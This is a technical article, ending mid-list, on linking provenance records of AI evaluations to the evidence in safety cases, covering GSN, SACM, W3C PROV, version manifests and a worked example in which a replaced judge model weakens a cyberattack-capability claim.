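# Linking Evaluation Provenance Graphs to the Evidence in Safety Cases

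## Safety arguments, evidence and provenance records

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes writing and reviewing safety cases as a central part of regulation in the nuclear, defence, aviation and railway industries. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Safety Cases* (2023) requires its delivery teams to maintain a safety case throughout a product's life. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" for arguments that may concern other properties, such as security.

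The evidence in a safety case includes test results, analyses and inspection reports. For an AI system, much of it comes from evaluations, in which a model attempts a set of tasks and people or programs grade its output. An evaluation result depends on the versions of the model, tasks, prompts, grader, tools and settings used. If a developer later changes one of these, the result may be weak evidence about the system now in use.

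A provenance graph stores, as linked nodes, the inputs, activities and people or programs that produced an artifact, such as an evaluation result. Engineers and researchers have proposed several ways to connect these graphs to safety cases, so that when a recorded input changes, the claims that depend on it are flagged. The proposals build on existing notations for arguments and for provenance.

### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

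Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram notation for safety arguments that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). In the fragment below, the strategy, context, assumption and solution come from examples in that standard, and the two goals that connect them are invented.

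| Element | Text | Links to other elements |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | System X is acceptably safe to operate | supported by S1 |
| Strategy S1 | Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards | supported by G2; in context of C1 and A1 |
| Context C1 | All identified system hazards | |
| Assumption A1 | All credible hazards have been identified | |
| Goal G2 | Hazard H1 can no longer occur | supported by Sn1 |
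| Solution Sn1 | Fault Tree for Hazard H1 | |

A goal is a sentence stating a claim that can be true or false. G1 is too broad to test directly, so the strategy S1 breaks it down by dealing with each hazard in turn. A full argument would have a goal like G2 for each hazard on the list. The context C1 refers to that list to define "all hazards". The assumption A1 is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, here that nobody has overlooked a hazard. The solution Sn1 refers to an item of evidence, a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to the hazard. GSN has one more core element, the justification, which gives the author's reason for a goal or strategy.

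The diagram uses only two relations. "Supported by" represents the reasoning and the evidence, and can run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. "In context of" attaches contexts, assumptions and justifications to goals and strategies. Links cannot form loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly, but one element may support several goals. Contexts and assumptions apply to the element they are attached to and to the whole argument beneath it. A change to the hazard list in C1 can therefore affect the claim at the top, as well as G2 and everything under it.

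The link from G2 to Sn1 is the author's assertion that the fault tree is enough to establish G2. Readers may disagree, and SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. Under the standard's rules, solutions themselves "make no claim" and must be noun phrases, because they are only references to evidence.

A solution's label in GSN can stay the same when the evidence behind it changes. If an analyst finds a failure missing from a fault tree and redraws the tree, the label "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" still fits, and nothing in the diagram changes. Similarly, the label "Results of the cyberattack evaluation" would read the same whether the team had tested last spring's model or this week's. Wei and colleagues, who include originators of GSN, list among the notation's limits that users describe evidence in natural language and that GSN has no built-in way to trace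 from the description to the actual artifact. A user can type a version number into the label or attach an input manifest (a list of the inputs, with versions, behind an item of evidence), but core GSN defines no field for either.

### An interchange standard that points to artifacts

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body that issues modelling standards, tried to fill this gap with the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). A metamodel defines which kinds of elements a model may contain and how they may connect, so that one tool can read models written by another. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists January 2013 as the date of the first version and October 2023 as the date of the latest formal version, 2.3. A beta of version 2.4 followed in September 2026.

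SACM keeps the argument and the evidence in separate packages and defines a bridge between them. In the argument package, a claim plays the part of a GSN goal. An element called an ArtifactReference cites an artifact, and a link called AssertedEvidence declares that the cited artifact supports the claim. The artifact has its own entry in an artifact package, with optional fields for a version and a date. Further elements can describe where the artifact came from:

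- a Resource gives the path or web address of the file;
- an Activity is a piece of work, with start and end times, that took artifacts as input or produced them;
- a Participant is a person, organisation or tool that took part;
- an Event is a moment in the artifact's life, such as its creation, modification or revocation.

OMG illustrates this with a design specification. A designer creates it in an activity named "Specify system design", a modelling tool stores it as a diagram, and a second activity, "Verify system design", later uses it as input. OMG calls such entries metadata or provenance information. A SACM file can therefore, in principle, hold both an argument and a fair amount of history about its evidence.

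In practice the standard leaves much of this to its users. A general-purpose relationship links two artifacts, and the author can explain its meaning in a name and a description. One team may write "derivedFrom" where another writes "based on", so a program cannot rely on either. The standard has also lacked a precise way to refer to outside files. In 2019 Wei and colleagues called this an open question and suggested a workaround, a property named "URI" whose description holds the file's location. In January 2026, OMG's issue list for the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM) still included the lack of a defined way to refer to a part inside an external document. OMG's draft notes on version 2.4 add a field for the address of an external document and another for a location within it. This is an improvement, but if somebody overwrites the file, the address leads to the new content without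 any sign of a change.

SACM 2.3 also lets authors mark the state of a claim. According to OMG, a claim may be asserted, assumed, axiomatic (true without further argument), in need of support, defeated by counter-evidence, or cited from elsewhere. No state is for a claim whose evidence was sound when cited but has since gone out of date. The closest is "needsSupport", which marks a claim whose supporting argument nobody has written yet.

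It is hard to judge how widely engineers use these features. De la Vara's *Current and Necessary Insights into SACM*, written soon after the standard's first release, reviewed 28 publications that mentioned the standard and found that its main weakness was having extremely few worked examples. A decade later, *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering safety-critical systems around their assurance cases, still reported no known tools that delivered the complete model-based cases SACM makes possible.

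### The W3C model of provenance

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a provenance standard in April 2013. It was developed outside safety engineering as a general model for any field, so that systems with different internal records could exchange provenance records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or a car. An activity takes place over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and may be a person, an organisation or running software.

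Relations between the types have past-tense names because they record what happened. An activity *used* an entity. An entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, so it did not exist until the activity finished producing it. One entity *wasDerivedFrom* another if it was made by transforming, updating or building on the earlier one. The relation *wasAssociatedWith* links an activity to the agent responsible for it.

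An AI evaluation fits this scheme fairly easily. The test run is an activity that used a model snapshot, a task set, a prompt and a configuration file to generate transcripts. Grading is a second activity that used the transcripts and a scoring guide to generate a score. The engineer who launched the run is an agent, and so is the judge model, a language model that grades another model's outputs. The wasDerivedFrom relation links the score to the transcripts, and the transcripts to the snapshot and the task set.

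The W3C model defines an entity as having "fixed aspects", which affects what a provenance graph can reveal about change. W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities because the location differs. By the same logic, an updated task set is a new entity, and the record of the old one stays the same. A score from the old task set therefore still has a correct history, but it has become stale evidence, meaning evidence produced from a version of an input that has since changed.

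If a PROV record shows that an activity used one thing and generated another, the second did not necessarily come from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint and never puts it on the canvas. In an evaluation, the unused input might be a software tool that the developer made available and the model never called. W3C leaves it to whoever writes the record to decide when a derivation exists. Software that follows every *used* link will therefore flag some inputs that had no effect, while software that follows only *wasDerivedFrom* links relies on somebody having judged the influence correctly. If the record lists the judge model only as an agent, a search along *used* and *wasDerivedFrom* never reaches it, even though a new judge could alter every score. PROV allows an agent to be an entity as well, so the record can show that the grading activity used the judge model,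 but only if somebody thinks to record it that way.

In *DesCert* (2022), Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues include PROV's core structures in the scheme they use to organise evidence about safety-critical software.

### Safety cases that change during operation

Neither SACM nor PROV requires anyone to revisit an argument after approval, and doing so was long discouraged. "Traditionally, a safety case is a static thing," said Ewen Denney, a safety researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020). Denney thought engineers should update it as they learn more about their hazards. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) explain in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that a traditional case exists to justify approval at design time, and having to change the argument afterwards suggests that it was invalid to begin with. But they also point out that systems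 typically change in operation, and an argument that was sound on the day of approval can fail later for that reason alone.

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed an alternative, the dynamic safety case, which engineers keep up to date during operation, partly with software that monitors for changes. The stated aim was proactive safety management, which means finding weaknesses in the safety argument before an accident exposes them. The four-page paper used an aviation example to set out principles and a lifecycle. It also identified what a formal version would need, but left its development to future research. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment*, a later paper that builds on the idea, sums up the purpose of a dynamic safety case as checking at run time whether the safety assumptions made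 at design time still hold.

Much of the later work uses measurements from the running system. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, tie measures of safety performance to the core artifacts of a safety case, mainly through the risk model behind the system's safety design. Wei and colleagues describe an approach from the DEIS project that links the assurance case to models of the system, which serve as its evidence. Sensor data update those models while the system runs, an algorithm evaluates the case at intervals, and a change in any of the models leads to recertification. In both approaches, the evidence can be measured or updated continuously. An evaluation score, by contrast, records a finished event and stays the same even if the model, the tasks or the judge later changes.

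### Two graphs with no path between them

The obstacle for AI evaluations can now be put exactly. An argument graph links claims to evidence, and its links are assertions that a reviewer can dispute. A provenance graph links evidence to the inputs and activities behind it, and its links are records of past events. These may be incomplete or mistaken, but they make no case for anything. Both kinds of graph point from a thing to what it depends on, so they would fit end to end:

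claim → … → solution ⇢ result → … → input

The solid arrows on the left belong to the safety case, and those on the right belong to the provenance graph. The dashed arrow connects the two graphs, and GSN lacks it. Without it, no program can get from one graph to the other, even if both are correct and complete.

When a developer replaces the judge model, the provenance graph gains a new entity, and perhaps a note that it is a revision of the old one. The solution in the safety case keeps its label, and the goal above it still counts as supported. Somebody has to notice the replacement, work out which scores came from the old judge, find the solutions that cite those scores, and follow the argument upwards from there. This is laborious because, as *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes, one change can set off a "ripple effect" through poorly structured documents.

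With the dashed arrow in place, software could do the search by following the arrows in reverse, from the changed input to the result, the solution and the claims above. Those claims would become suspect, meaning they need re-assessment because something they rely on has changed. A suspect claim may still be true, since the new judge might give every answer the same grade as the old one did.

The arrow alone would not be enough. The record also has to include the input that changed, and the example of the judge shows that it may not. Software also needs a record of which version is currently in use, which a history of past runs does not supply, because a newer task set may exist without anyone having adopted it. Contexts need the same treatment as solutions because they can also refer to outside artifacts, and a change to a context spreads down the argument as well as up. Somebody also has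 to decide how far up a flag should travel. Nearly every item of evidence ultimately supports the top claim, so a rule that followed every link would put the whole safety case in doubt after each small update.

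## Version numbers and input lists attached to evidence nodes

The simplest way to connect an argument to its provenance is to write the inputs on the solution itself. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposed doing this for arguments in GSN. Software could then compare version numbers to find some of the evidence that a change has invalidated.

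### Four annotations on each solution

The proposal adds four pieces of information to every solution. The right-hand column below shows the values that Jaradat, Graydon and Bate gave for one solution in their example, an analysis of the software behind a vehicle's fuel gauge.

| Annotation | What it records | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence version | Which edition of the evidence the argument cites | v1.0 |
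| Input manifest | Every input behind the evidence, with its version | {(Uppaal, 1.5), (Architecture, 1.0)} |
| Lifecycle phase | The stage of development that produced the evidence | Software Architecture Design |
| Safety standard reference | The clause that requires the evidence, and how strict the requirement is | §7.4.5-b and Annex D.2.2, ASIL "C" |

The clause belongs to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and ASIL C is the second strictest of its four safety levels. Uppaal is a model checker, a program that explores the states a modelled system can reach. The manifest lists Uppaal as well as the design document, so a new version of Uppaal would call the analysis into question just as a new architecture would. The same format can list a judge model, which is also a tool in this sense.

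Goals and contexts get a simpler annotation, the version number of any artifact they refer to. This helps find claims about designs that no longer exist. The software can also use the annotation to identify the current version of an artifact, if engineers keep the annotation up to date.

The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why contexts need versions too. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat recall it in a follow-up to *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*. Engineers had reused part of the navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, the software tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space, and the rocket crashed about forty seconds after take-off. A manifest listing only the code would not have flagged a problem, since the code was the same as before. Only a context naming the rocket the code was meant for could have flagged it.

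### Three checks and an extension

With these annotations in place, software can run three checks:

- **Conflicting citations.** It looks for two versions of the same item of evidence cited in one argument.
- **Out-of-date inputs.** It compares every manifest with the artifact versions it knows about.
- **Known changes.** When an engineer reports that an artifact has changed, it searches for manifests that contain an old version.

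The check for out-of-date inputs has an exact definition. Write a manifest as m = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}, where each a is an artifact and each v its version. Given a known artifact version (a, v), the evidence is out of date if

∃i : a = aᵢ ∧ v > vᵢ

In words, the manifest contains the same artifact with a lower version number. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate note that tracking versions this way is not new. The programming tool make, for example, rebuilds a file when something it depends on has changed. Their contribution was to apply the idea to safety arguments. None of the three checks uses the lifecycle phase or the reference to a standard. The reference might help when a change alters the required safety level, but Jaradat and colleagues had not yet worked out how.

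The "greater than" sign suits documents, whose version numbers normally increase, but it works less well for AI models. If a developer replaces one company's judge model with another's, neither version is higher. If a developer returns to an older model after a problem, the version in use is lower than the one in the manifest, so the formula doesn't flag evidence about a model that is no longer running. A safer rule for evaluations would flag any recorded version that differs from the one in use.

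A manifest lists only direct inputs, so it can miss changes further upstream. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate illustrate this gap with an example that starts with life testing, in which engineers run a component for a long time to establish how reliable it is. That reliability figure goes into a Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part can fail and what would follow. The FMEA then feeds a fault tree, whose manifest would list the FMEA but not the life tests. If new tests showed that the component fails more often, the fault tree would still appear current until somebody updated the FMEA.

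If every input has its own manifest, software can start with the fault tree's inputs, add the inputs of those inputs, and continue until it finds nothing new. The resulting set is the closure of the manifest, and here it includes the life tests. Running the same checks on the closure would flag the fault tree as soon as the new test results arrived. Together, these manifests already form a small provenance graph, and computing a closure means following all its links backwards from one item.

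### A worked example from a fuel gauge

The example in the 2014 paper is the Fuel Level Estimation System, which measures the fuel in a heavy road vehicle and warns the driver when it is low. Running out of fuel is dangerous because the engine also powers the steering and brakes. The software has five threads, which are parts that run in turn on one processor. One thread, FuelEstimation, calculates the amount of fuel, and another, FuelLevelWarning, determines when to warn the driver.

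One goal in the argument is that the architecture is free from livelock, a fault in which threads stay busy without making progress. The solution S:CtrlFloAn, which refers to the control flow analysis made with Uppaal, supports this goal. Its manifest is in the table above. A broader goal higher in the argument, that the estimator's architecture is free from common errors, is annotated "v1.0".

Suppose an engineer simplifies the design by removing FuelEstimation and moving its tasks into FuelLevelWarning. The architecture becomes version 1.1, and the engineer updates the version number in the part of the argument that describes what these threads do. A program can then compare (Architecture, 1.1) there with (Architecture, 1.0) in the manifest of S:CtrlFloAn and, since 1.1 is greater, flag the analysis as out of date. It can also flag the broader goal, which is still annotated with version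 1.0. That goal may now contain false statements about the architecture or refer to a thread that no longer exists.

The program can raise the flag only if the engineer has updated at least one annotation. If nobody had, all the version numbers in the argument would still agree, and the program would report no problem. Each solution also needs a manifest. The published figure shows one only for the control flow analysis, and a program could not flag the data flow analysis beside it without one.

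Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had neither implemented the checks nor tested whether they would be feasible or useful. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat then applied the same annotations to a second change in the fuel system, built by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. In this scenario, engineers merge the two threads to make room for a feature that estimates the remaining driving distance. The researchers listed the affected parts of the safety case by hand, including two outdated items of evidence: a check that the software's interfaces were consistent and a test of its internal interfaces. They had still not studied whether a tool for the checks would be feasible or worthwhile.

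In the same example, the manifest of the interface check lists version 1.0 of the code, while the test beside it lists version 3.2, a mismatch that a program might have caught. By the formula above, the interface check was out of date even before the change to version 3.3. This may be only an error in the figure, but the same numbers appear in a table, and the text attributes the flag to the new version.

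In *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat (2018) later used safety contracts to link safety requirements to the design and the argument. These contracts can be used to compare the failure rates assumed in a safety analysis with those observed in operation. The comparison can reveal that evidence was wrong even though none of its inputs has a new version.

### The same annotations on an AI evaluation

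The rest of this section uses a constructed example. A developer's safety case contains the goal G5, "The deployed model succeeds at fewer than 5% of cyberattack tasks of class K." A context, C5, defines class K and, as the standard of proof, requires the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate to be below 5%. The solution Sn5, "Results of the class K evaluation," supports G5.

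To produce these results, the developer ran the model once on each of 400 tasks. The model ran inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and returns the results of its actions. Each run left a transcript, and a judge model used a rubric to classify the attack in it as successful or not. A script then counted the successes and generated a summary.

| Artifact | Version | Input manifest |
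|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1.0 | {(Model, 1.0), (Scaffold, 2.0), (Task set, 1.0)} |
| Scores | 1.0 | {(Transcripts, 1.0), (Judge, 1.0), (Rubric, 1.0)} |
| Summary, cited by Sn5 | 1.0 | {(Scores, 1.0)} |

The closure of the summary's manifest contains the scores, the transcripts, the judge, the rubric, the model, the scaffold and the task set. The example omits the counting script and the settings of the model and judge for brevity, but a real manifest should include them.

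Developers would not have to type all this by hand. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), already logs much of it for each evaluation. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* documentation lists fields for the model, models in other roles such as grader, the task version, the scorers and their settings, software package versions, and the commit, which identifies a saved state of the code. Another field records whether the code had unsaved changes when the evaluation ran. If it did, the commit alone does not identify what ran. The dataset entry has a name, a location and sample identifiers but no version, so a program building a manifest would have to take that from the task or the commit.

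### Replacing the judge

The developer now replaces judge 1.0 with judge 2.0 and records this as the version in use. The flag travels as follows:

1. The program searches the manifests for older versions of the judge and finds (Judge, 1.0) in the manifest of the scores. The scores are stale.
2. The summary's own manifest contains only (Scores, 1.0), and no newer scores exist yet, so a check of direct inputs finds nothing. The closure, however, contains the old judge. The summary is stale as well.
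3. Sn5 cites the summary, so the program flags Sn5.
4. G5 rests on Sn5 and becomes a suspect claim. Whether the flag should continue to the goals above G5 depends on rules for propagation, which the 2014 proposal does not supply.

The transcripts are not flagged because their manifest lists the model, the scaffold and the tasks, and none of these has changed. Only the verdicts on the transcripts are in doubt, so the developer can have the new judge grade the 400 stored transcripts without running the model again.

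Inspect supports this directly. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to grade an existing log with several grader models in turn. By default, Inspect adds the new scores to the old ones in the log, but a user can choose to overwrite them. Another documentation page, UK AISI's *inspect score*, describes an option that replaces the grader recorded in the log with another model. Keeping both sets of scores lets the developer list every transcript on which the graders disagree.

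Regrading produces version 2.0 of the scores and of the summary, and the developer points Sn5 to the new summary. If another part of the safety case still cites summary 1.0, the check for conflicting citations will find it.

### From 8 successes to 17

The old judge counted 8 successes in 400 tasks, or 2%. The new judge counts 17, or 4.25%. Both rates are below 5%, but C5 uses the upper limit of a confidence interval.

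The "exact" interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes when every task has the same success rate p. For k successes in n tasks, the upper limit of a 95% interval is the value of p that satisfies

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

The upper limit is the value of p at which a result of k or lower would happen 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the value at which a result of k or higher would happen 2.5% of the time. SciPy, a Python library, can compute both.

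| Judge | Successes in 400 | Success rate | Exact 95% interval | Upper limit below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.00% | 0.87% to 3.90% | Yes |
| 2.0 | 17 | 4.25% | 2.49% to 6.72% | No |

If the true rate were 5%, an evaluation of this size would produce 8 or fewer successes about 0.2% of the time, so the old count of 8 was strong evidence against a rate that high. It would produce 17 or fewer about 29% of the time, so the new count of 17 is only weak evidence. The upper limit stays below 5% with 11 successes but not with 12, so four more successes than the old count would have been enough to change the outcome.

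*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same interval to the probability that a model produces harmful output. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the exact interval as wider than necessary and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The choice makes little difference in this example, since the Wilson upper limits are also 3.9% and 6.7%. Dependence between tasks would be a more serious problem. If the 400 tasks were really 80 scenarios in five variants each, success on one variant would make success on the others more likely, and both intervals would probably be too narrow.

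The evidence is now current, but it no longer supports G5. The developer could weaken the claim to a limit of 7%, if the rest of the argument still holds with that limit. The developer could also run more tasks, but if the success rate stayed at 4.25%, the upper limit would drop below 5% only after more than 3,000 tasks.

The easiest next step is to find out which judge is right by having people read the transcripts on which the two disagree. There are at least nine. If the new judge confirmed all eight of the old successes and added nine, and the readers accepted no more than three of the nine, the total would be 11 or fewer and G5 would still hold. This assumes that both judges were right about the 383 transcripts they marked as failures, so the readers should check a sample of those too.

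A judge with a higher version number is not necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring models in two families of judges on four datasets, keeping the responses fixed. After correcting for the number of tests, it found a significant gain in accuracy for only one of the six upgrades, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next, and only on two datasets.

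Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked at what happens to the scores. They had the old and new versions of three open-weight judges, models whose weights are public, score the same machine-learning research proposals:

- The newer Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations.
- The newer Gemma was stricter on a small test set, but on the main set the difference was too small to be sure of.
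- The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different and relevant justification for each.

In later tests on commercial models, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made scores stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, while switching between two DeepSeek models made them more lenient by 0.42. A developer therefore cannot predict whether a new judge will raise or lower a success count. The study concerned ratings of proposals, so the size of these shifts may not carry over to pass-or-fail verdicts on cyberattacks. But changing the scoring method can also greatly change safety measurements. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured an information leakage rate of 39.3% when a program scored the responses by searching for keywords, and 4.4% when a judge model scored them.

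It would be convenient to skip regrading and adjust the old result by a fixed amount. Zhang and Yang tested this for Qwen and Gemma by fitting a straight line from old scores to new ones. The line accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how scores shifted from one proposal to the next. They recommend a trial of about 200 calls to the new judge before it scores anything important, with three possible outcomes:

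- If the judge can no longer tell good items from bad, do not use it.
- If it ranks items differently, score everything again or keep the old judge.
- If it is only stricter or more lenient overall, calibrate the scores.

With 400 transcripts, a full regrade costs only about twice as much as the trial, so there is little reason to calibrate. Even so, it is worth checking whether the judge still works. A broken judge that failed every transcript would agree with the old judge on 98% of them, so the trial set needs plenty of transcripts that people have already confirmed as successes.

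### Changes that need new runs

If the developer instead gives the model better tools and calls the result scaffold 2.1, the program finds (Scaffold, 2.0) in the manifest of the transcripts, so the transcripts are stale, as are the scores and summary derived from them. No judge can tell from the old transcripts what the model would do with the new tools, so the developer has to run all 400 tasks again and grade the results.

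| Changed input | First stale artifact | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge or rubric | Scores | Grade the stored transcripts again |
| Task set | Transcripts | Run the new or changed tasks, then grade them |
| Scaffold | Transcripts | Run all the tasks again, then grade them |
| Model | Transcripts | Run all the tasks again, then grade them |

A change to the task set also affects the transcripts, but maybe only some of them. If the developer rewrites 20 tasks, the other 380 transcripts still show what the model does on the unchanged tasks. The manifest lists the task set as one artifact with one version number, so the program flags everything. If the manifest had an entry for each task, the program could flag only the 20 affected transcripts. Inspect already lets users mark individual samples in a log as invalid, with a timestamp and optionally an author and a reason. When it runs a set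 of evaluations, it automatically retries logs that contain invalid samples.

Some edits to the task set need no new runs. Suppose a task file contains both the instructions for the model and the answer for the judge, and the developer corrects the answer. The model's instructions haven't changed, so regrading the existing outputs is enough. But the manifest shows a new version of the whole file, which makes the runs look outdated. Storing instructions and answers as separate artifacts would avoid this false alarm, though it would make the manifest longer.

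New runs also introduce chance. When two judges grade the same transcripts, the difference in the count comes from the judging, but when the model attempts the tasks again, it may succeed on different ones even if the change had no real effect. With a true success rate of 2%, the number of successes would usually lie between 3 and 14, and about one evaluation in nine would give 12 or more, enough to push the upper limit above 5%. A developer who reruns an evaluation after a trivial change to the scaffold may therefore lose support for G5 by chance, and one who reruns it until the result is good enough can obtain support that means very little. Recording every run would at least let reviewers see the repeated attempts.

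### Two evaluations that share a judge

Suppose the safety case has a second solution, Sn6, under G5. For Sn6, an outside firm wrote its own 150 tasks in class K and ran the same model on them in its own scaffold. It counted one success, which gives an exact upper limit of 3.7% on the success rate. Sn6 would be enough to support G5 even if Sn5 had to be removed.

Safety engineers value this kind of arrangement. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes two ways in which several items can support a claim. In a complementary argument, each item covers part of the claim, so all are needed. In an alternative argument, each item supports the claim independently, so some confidence remains if one fails. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare an argument with two such "legs" to a system with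 two different versions of a component, either of which can do the job. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that two sources of evidence could increase confidence in a claim about an AI system if they rest on sufficiently different mechanisms.

On the GSN diagram, Sn5 and Sn6 look like two independent legs, with different authors, tasks and scaffolds. But the outside firm had used the developer's judge to grade its transcripts. Comparing the two closures reveals this:

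closure(Sn5) ∩ closure(Sn6) = {(Model, 1.0), (Judge, 1.0)}

Both evaluations are meant to test the same model, so sharing it is harmless. The shared judge is a weakness because if judge 1.0 tends to miss a certain kind of successful attack, it will do so in both evaluations. Counting two missed successes among the firm's 150 tasks would be enough to raise the upper limit of Sn6 above 5%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a judge has a blind spot large enough to make a dangerous model look safe. If two evaluations use different judges with unrelated blind spots, the chance that both mislead the developer is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they share a judge, it may be as high as 10%, in which case the second evaluation gives no protection against this kind of error. It still helps against other errors, such as a set of tasks that happened to be too hard.

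Yang and colleagues had the same judge grade each item several times, took a majority vote, and measured how strongly the judge's errors were correlated. For the Qwen3 judges, the correlation on one dataset was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that all the votes on an item are right or wrong together. Five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The correlation between Sn5 and Sn6 could be lower, because they use different tasks rather than repeated votes on the same items. But the results suggest that a judge's errors are mostly systematic, and such errors can carry over to similar tasks.

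The manifests contain the information needed to find shared inputs, although the three checks in the 2014 proposal do not include this search. Software could compare the closures of every pair of solutions under a goal and list the artifacts they share, excluding those the goal itself is about. Reviewers could then ask for a different judge or for human grading before counting the solutions as separate support.

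When the developer replaces the judge, the program uses the manifests to flag Sn5 and Sn6 together, showing that both sets of transcripts need regrading before G5 has any current support. Without manifests, the developer might have noticed only the problem with Sn5 and relied on Sn6 while repairing it.

Having closures that share only the model does not prove that the evidence is independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) draws on research on multi-legged arguments to argue that diverse evidence need not give independent support. Yang and colleagues also tested juries of different judge models, and these too were less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. Two judges from different companies would appear as separate nodes in a provenance graph, but they might share training data or biases that are not recorded in either manifest.

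## How far a change spreads through the argument

In the constructed example, a new judge put goal G5 in doubt, and the flag stopped there because the version annotations have no rule for passing it on. But other goals rely on G5, perhaps including a claim that the model is safe to release. Tim Kelly and John McDermid had already worked out how to trace such doubt to the goals that depend on it in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which draws on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. Several later methods adapt their rules.

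### Damage and recovery

Kelly and McDermid divide the work into two phases. In the damage phase, an engineer recognises a challenge to the safety case, such as a design change or operating data that contradict a prediction. The engineer puts a cross on the GSN element that the challenge affects and follows the links from it. Two rules determine where the damage can go:

- A change to a goal, strategy or solution calls into question its links to the elements above it, the elements below it and its contexts.
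- A change to a context or assumption calls into question every element that cites it and everything beneath those elements. The first rule then applies to each of them.

Applied mechanically, these rules could soon mark most of an argument as potentially affected. Kelly and McDermid call the approach pessimistic because it finds a change's potential effect, which may be larger than its actual effect. At each step, the engineer decides whether the change is benign, and if it is, the change spreads no further. They recommend recording the reason for each decision so that later readers can check it. fortiss' *Assurance Case Maintenance* describes a tool, ExplicitCase, that divides the work in the same way. An engineer marks an element as challenged, which turns it red, and the tool colours the potentially affected elements yellow for the engineer to review.

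Kelly and McDermid's example is a nuclear reactor's trip system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Its safety case claims that the system responds in under 5 seconds. One branch of the argument relies on a static timing analysis, which finds the slowest path through the code without running it and gives a worst-case time of 2.7 seconds. Another branch relies on tests, in which the slowest response took 2.4 seconds. After the safety case has been accepted, somebody finds a flaw in the timing analysis tool.

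The damage spreads from the analysis results to the claim that the analysis found the slowest path, then to the figure of 2.7 seconds, and potentially to the 5-second claim. The engineer can pause at that last claim, because the tests still support it with more than two seconds to spare. But the argument is now weaker, because tests can miss a slow path that an analysis would find. The engineer could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair, build a different branch, or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid prefer to repeat the analysis, because only the tool was at fault.

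In the recovery phase, the engineer repairs the argument from the top down. If the new analysis gave 2.9 seconds, the engineer would keep the 5-second claim, change 2.7 to 2.9 in the goal below it, and point the solution to the new results. A repair is also a change, so the engineer has to check that it damages nothing else. In this case, the new analysis must be consistent with the assumption that the instruction times are correct.

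The gap between 2.9 and 5 seconds is a safety margin. Kelly and McDermid compare such margins to a car's "crumple zone" because they absorb a change before it reaches the claims above. G5 also had a margin, since the old judge gave an upper limit of 3.9% and the goal allowed 5%, but it was too small to absorb the change to 6.7% under the new judge. When a flag first appears, nobody knows how far the result will move, so a margin can justify clearing a claim only after somebody has produced the new result or bounded the shift.

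### Evidence that rests on other evidence

The rules above start from a solution, but the change may have started in something the solution depends on, such as the life tests behind the fault tree. GSN has no links between items of evidence, so Kelly and McDermid advise resolving these dependencies before tracing the effects through the argument. Software can do this by first computing the closure of each input manifest, then trace upward from every solution it has flagged.

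de la Vara, Nair and colleagues, in *Towards a Model-Based Evolutionary Chain of Evidence for Compliance with Safety Standards*, call a set of related items a chain of evidence. They propose to find these chains in the safety standards themselves. If a standard says that module testing takes source code as input, a change to the code makes the associated test results inadequate. Some attributes of an item may not matter to the rest of the chain, so they also plan to identify which ones do. A survey of 15 respondents from the project's partners had found 27 types of traceability between types of evidence, which suggests that a single "depends on" link would lose a good deal of information.

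Their list of situations in which evidence stops being adequate includes several that version numbers cannot reveal:

- A railway operator moves a certified system from the Brussels–Paris line to the Rome–Milan line.
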